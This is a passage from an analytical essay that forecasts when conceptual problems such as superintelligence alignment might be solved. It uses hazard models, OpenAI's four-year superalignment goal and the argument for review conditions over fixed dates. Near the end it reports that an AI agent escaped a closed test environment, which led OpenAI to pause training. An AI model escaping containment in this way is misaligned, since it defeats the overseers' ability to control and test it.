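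Faster proofs would still save time, but the time needed to find a statement limits how much. If finding the statement takes half the total time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the total falls by 45%, and even instant proofs would only cut it by half (own calculation).

AI may also become good at finding statements. In May 2026 François Charton of the company AxiomMath said that "Theory building is completely out of reach right now", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis was proved six months later, so any claim from that spring about the limits of AI is open to doubt. But the proof is only indirect evidence that AI can choose new statements, because Riemann had chosen this one in 1859.

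AI models have shown signs of a related ability. The same article describes an Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years. Mathematicians had followed Erdős in using probability theory on it, but GPT-5.4 Pro took a different approach and found a proof of less than a page. Alignment theorists need to change the question as well as the approach, and changing the question is harder to check.

AI could also speed up the testing of definitions. Soares and colleagues rejected one design after another because each failed some requirement, and finding such failures is a well-defined task once someone has stated the requirements formally. The logical induction criterion is valued largely because many desirable properties follow from it, and a computer can check those derivations. An AI system could propose hundreds of criteria and discard the ones that fail. People would still have to decide which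 properties to require, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about that.

Acceptance of new frameworks is likely to remain slow. Physics World observes that a new framework, unlike a proof, is never simply correct, and that mathematicians judge it by whether it keeps turning up in their own work. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) expects machines to generate more of the proofs, while the purpose of mathematics remains to ask questions and to understand. If alignment theory develops the same way, the number of theorems about shutdown could grow very quickly without researchers agreeing on which, if any, solves the problem.

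## Setting a date for an unsolved conceptual problem

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people, and the problem is how to make it follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that it had no solution and would need scientific breakthroughs.

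If we assume that conceptual problems behave like stated conjectures, and that people would recognise a solution when they saw one, then the record of conjectures gives a probability of a solution by any given date.

### The chance of a solution by a given date

The table shows the chance that someone solves an open problem within 4, 10 and 20 years (own calculation). The last three rows depend on the problem's age, which is ten years here.

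| Model | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1% (Hisano and Sornette) | 3.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Constant hazard, half-life of 117 years (Bergal) | 2.3% | 5.8% | 11% |
| Inverse Gaussian (Hisano and Sornette) | 0.4% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Gamma mixture fitted to the Kourovka Notebook | 11% | 22% | 34% |
| Laplace's rule with yearly trials | 27% | 48% | 65% |

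The choice of model affects the four-year chance more than the choice of data does. Under the exponential (constant-hazard) model, switching from one Wikipedia list to the other changes the chance by a factor of 1.7. With Hisano and Sornette's list, switching from the exponential to the inverse Gaussian changes it by a factor of ten, although they found no significant difference in how well the two models fitted. Laplace's rule, which uses no list, gives nearly 70 times the chance from the inverse Gaussian.

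The models disagree so much because hardly any of the data cover young problems. Hisano and Sornette's fit leaves out proof times under 20 years, so a forecast for a problem between ten and fourteen years old depends entirely on the shape of the curve they chose. The models would benefit from more lists like the Kourovka Notebook, but not from more famous conjectures.

Laplace's rule is probably the worst choice in the table for a conceptual problem, since a problem that still lacks an agreed statement is the kind of slow case Sevilla and Erdil warn about. The inverse Gaussian at least has a suitable shape, since its hazard starts near zero and rises. On the historical record alone, a few per cent seems a reasonable chance of a solution within four years. At the rate of 16% a year seen on Smale's list in 2025 and 2026, the four-year chance would be 47% (own calculation), so the estimate depends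 heavily on whether AI's gains in mathematics carry over to conceptual problems.

One can also work backwards from a proposed date to the hazard it requires. If the hazard is constant, a 50% chance of a solution within m years requires a hazard of ln 2/m, which is 17% a year for four years, 7% for ten and 3.5% for twenty. A 90% chance requires 58%, 23% and 12% (own calculation). One can then ask whoever proposed the date why the problem should have a hazard that high.

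### How wide the forecast is

Even a forecaster who knew the hazard exactly could not name a useful date. Under a constant hazard, the central 90% interval for the remaining wait runs from the time when 5% of such problems have fallen to the time when 95% have:

−ln(0.95)/λ to −ln(0.05)/λ.

At a constant hazard of λ = 0.01 per year, the 90% interval for the time to a solution is about 5 to 300 years, or roughly 2032 to 2326 for a problem open at the end of 2026. A higher hazard makes both limits earlier, but the upper limit is still 58 times the lower. At 10% a year, the interval is six months to 30 years. For a problem that has been open for ten years, the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule gives six months to 190 years (own calculation).

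A planner who wants a single date might choose the median, which is 69 years from now if the chance of a solution is 1% a year. There is a 70% chance that the solution will come more than 30 years before or after that date. It would take 230 years for a solution to become 90% likely (own calculation).

### Plans that need several solutions

A research plan often depends on more than one solution. Suppose it needs five problems solved within ten years, and each has the same constant hazard λ, independently of the others. The chance that all five fall in time is

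(1 − e^(−10λ))^5,

while the chance that at least one falls is 1 − e^(−50λ). At 1% a year, these are about 8 in a million and 39%. At 10% a year, they are 10% and 99%. Steady news of solutions is therefore compatible with a plan that is almost certain to fail.

For an even chance of solving all five problems on time, each needs an 87% chance, or a hazard of about 20% a year. Progress on most of the problems is a poor sign that the plan is nearly complete, because even if all five are equally hard, the wait for the last one after the other four are solved takes up 44% of the total time on average (own calculation). The difficulty may also be uneven. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a question may carry essentially all of its difficulty, so that solving the other parts helps very little.

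Independence is a doubtful assumption when the same AI tools could help with all five. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike of Anthropic, reports that Claude was writing almost all of the company's research code by January 2026. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams there said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that better tools raise the yearly chance of solving each of the five problems to 10%, and that otherwise it stays at 1% for all five. Each problem then has a 20% chance of being solved within ten years. The table compares this case with one in which the problems are independent (own calculation).

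| Case | Each problem | All five | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% a year | 9.5% | 8 in a million | 39% |
| Independent, 10% a year | 63% | 10% | 99% |
| Shared chance of better tools | 20% | 2.0% | 51% |
| Independent, same chance for each problem as with shared tools | 20% | 0.03% | 68% |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the shared cause. It makes success on all five problems about 59 times as likely, because they tend to be solved together, but it makes at least one success less likely, because they also tend to stay open together. The correlation therefore helps a plan that needs every solution, while a plan that needs only one of five approaches to work is less likely to succeed than an estimate assuming independence would suggest.

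Nearly all of the 2% comes from the case in which the tools work, so the estimate is only as reliable as the one-in-five guess. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives a reason to lower that guess for conceptual problems. It argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, but that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions, and that this is unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026. If so, better tools would raise the hazard for problems that already have a precise statement and leave it near 1% for those that don't. A five-problem plan with even one problem of the second kind would then have at most a 1.5% chance of finishing in ten years, even if the other four had a hazard of 10% (own calculation).

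AI tools can also lead separate research efforts to make the same mistakes. A reader of Leike's post pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different errors. If closely related models both do the research and check it, the same subtle error could appear in all five supposed solutions, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are correct.

### What a missed date teaches

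If a conjecture's chance of being solved each year is known and constant, missing a target date doesn't change how much longer the solution should be expected to take. At 1% a year, the median remaining wait is 69 years when someone sets a four-year goal, and it is still 69 years if the goal expires unmet.

Nobody knows the hazard of a conceptual problem, though. Imagine a forecaster in July 2023 who thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 20% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1%. An easy problem stays open for four years with probability e^(−0.8), or 0.449, and a hard one with probability e^(−0.04), or 0.961. If nobody has solved the problem by July 2027, Bayes' rule gives

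P(hard | still open) = (0.5 × 0.961)/(0.5 × 0.961 + 0.5 × 0.449) = 0.68.

The chance of a solution in the next four years drops from 29% to 20%, and the expected remaining wait grows from 52 years to 70. The median date, by which the forecaster gives even odds of a solution, changes more, from 2034 in the 2023 forecast to 2058 in the 2027 forecast (own calculation). A forecaster who moves a date by 24 years after a four-year delay has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

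An upper limit on the difficulty would change this conclusion. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if the effort needed is certainly no more than y, the chance of success per extra unit of effort after z units without success is

1/(z · (ln y − ln z)).

The chance of solving the problem per extra person-year falls until the work done so far (z) reaches about 37% of the limit (y), then rises because the remaining possibilities are running out. With a limit of 1,000 person-years, the chance is 0.43% after 100 person-years, 0.27% after 368 and 1.05% after 900 (own calculation). It is hard to see what would set such a limit for alignment. Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems of unknown difficulty include writing down a concrete description of human values.

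We also learn less from a missed date if people did not do the work. OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen sources, the team never received close to that amount. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years. If only those ten months counted as a real attempt, the probability that the problem is hard would rise from 50% to 54% instead of 68% (own calculation). Other groups kept working on alignment, so the right figure is presumably between 54% and 68%.

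It may be unclear whether the goal has been missed. By OpenAI's definition, a solution has to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This standard is sensible, but people can disagree about when it has been met. The goal can also change. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike confirmed that the goal included aligning systems much smarter than people, and that an AI system able to do alignment research at roughly human level was only a step towards it. In the 2026 post, Leike still calls aligning superintelligence unsolved but describes the job as building that research system and being able to trust it. A lab could do this by July 2027 without solving the original problem.

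Leike's interim targets were easier to check. The team was supposed to have a good idea by mid-2025 of which techniques would work, leaving mostly engineering, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. Leike's post suggests that the automated researcher was about on schedule in January 2026, when it was "in sight", but that Anthropic had made little progress on supervising AI in hard tasks without clear right answers, despite focusing on this for much of 2025. Conceptual problems are tasks of that kind, so well before 2027 forecasters had reason to lower the odds of solving them.

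### Research that will miss the date

If a theoretical research programme has a 3.9% chance of solving its problem within four years, it will be unfinished at a four-year deadline about 96% of the time. Whether to start it therefore depends mostly on how much the unfinished work would be worth.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that unfinished theoretical research can be worth a lot even if powerful AI arrives decades before people could complete it, because researchers can hand the partial theory to AI systems and direct them to continue it. Researchers can direct the AI better if people already understand the theory well, so Nesov wants as much partial progress as possible beforehand, particularly in decision theory and the theory of agents. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

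One commenter on Nesov's post replied that short timelines still make such research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. Work on theory also takes time away from testing current systems and from policy, and a flawed theory could lead the AI researchers in the wrong direction. In 2024, after OpenAI's superalignment team broke up, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman described an approach that, in Kahn's account, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

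Nesov seems right that work can still have value after missing its date, but somebody has to pick it up. Another commenter doubted that AI systems would pursue research that the leaders of AI companies did not respect. A third answered that outside researchers could use publicly available models. OpenAI's record supports the doubt. Kahn's sources said that managers there routinely refused the superalignment team's requests for extra chips, even though the company had publicly called the team's work vital. A theorist who hopes to hand over unfinished work should therefore also write down which results would count as progress, so that people outside the field can see why it deserves computing time.

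### Dates, conditions and reviews

People have good reasons for setting dates that have nothing to do with forecasting. Leike told Filan that OpenAI chose four years because the goal was ambitious but felt achievable, and a solution by then would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. If AI advanced slowly, the problem would be less urgent and the work could take longer. The date therefore reflected when people might need a solution. Such a need can justify spending more on a problem, but it makes a solution by that date more likely only if the spending follows.

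Bonatti and Hörner's *Collaborating* (2011) also makes a formal economic case for deadlines. It models a team working on a project that may not succeed, where no member can see how hard the others are working. Members put off work in the hope that others will do it, and larger teams take longer. A deadline helps, but closer monitoring does not necessarily. Alignment shares some of these features, since OpenAI planned to share its results widely and every other lab would have gained from a solution that OpenAI paid for.

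Zhang, a marketing professor at MIT, studies a firm that pays someone to develop a product. As time passes without success, doubts about the project grow, much as they did for the forecaster above. The firm must then offer a larger reward for late success, which gives the developer a reason to wait. A hard, early deadline removes that reason and can be more profitable for the firm.

These results apply less well to a problem that people cannot abandon. Zhang's firm can drop a product when time runs out, but nobody could sensibly drop the alignment of superintelligence in July 2027 while companies kept building towards it. If everyone expects the work to go on, the deadline has much less effect. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) analyses teams that don't know how much effort a breakthrough needs, and finds that members postpone their work and then rush at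 the last minute. That delay would be harmful for a conceptual problem, where people have to work out what to prove before they can prove it. A hard deadline therefore makes more sense for one team's funding or one approach than for the whole problem.

The alternative to setting a date is to wait for a result before taking the next step. OpenAI moved in this direction on 30 November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit is to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI also said that in September, on a date no forecast could have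 supplied, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

A condition stays correct however long the problem takes, which is a large advantage when the 90% interval runs from 5 to 300 years. The drawback is delay. A lab that had to wait for the solution of one problem with a 1% annual hazard would have an 82% chance of still waiting after 20 years. If it needed solutions to all five problems in the earlier plan, the average wait would be 228 years (own calculation). Few companies or governments would keep to such a rule, so in practice a condition has to require less than a full solution, such as good evidence that people can monitor a particular system. OpenAI's proposal does require less, but according to Constantin it sets no first limit and names nobody to check compliance.

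A condition also works only if people can tell when it has been met. Leike described to Filan a company that could earn a billion dollars a week from a system that is probably aligned. Some experts are still worried, so the company waits a week. Their tests are inconclusive, so it waits another, and the pressure to go ahead grows. Leike concluded that researchers must get much better at measuring alignment. Until they do, a company could waive a condition for the same commercial reasons that might make it ignore a date.

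Some decisions have to be made while the problem is still open. A funder has to renew a grant or let it lapse, and a government may have to decide about a powerful system before anyone has solved the problems it raises. In these cases the decision sets the date, and the historical rates in the table of probabilities clearly favor planning for the problem to still be open then. OpenAI made some allowance for this in a footnote to its 2023 announcement, saying it hoped its findings would help people plan even if it lacked high confidence in a solution.

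For most conceptual problems, it is probably best to fix a date for reviewing the work and to set a condition that must be met before any step that would be dangerous without a solution. At each review, reviewers can ask how much work went into the problem, whether anyone has found a better statement of it, and how much the estimate of its difficulty should change. The answers are more useful if the reviewers have agreed beforehand what would change their minds. Sempere did this when testing Laplace's rule, promising to become more sceptical of the rule if the count fell outside its 99% interval. It also helps to make somebody responsible for carrying out the review, since the three-year count for Sempere's test still seems to be missing.
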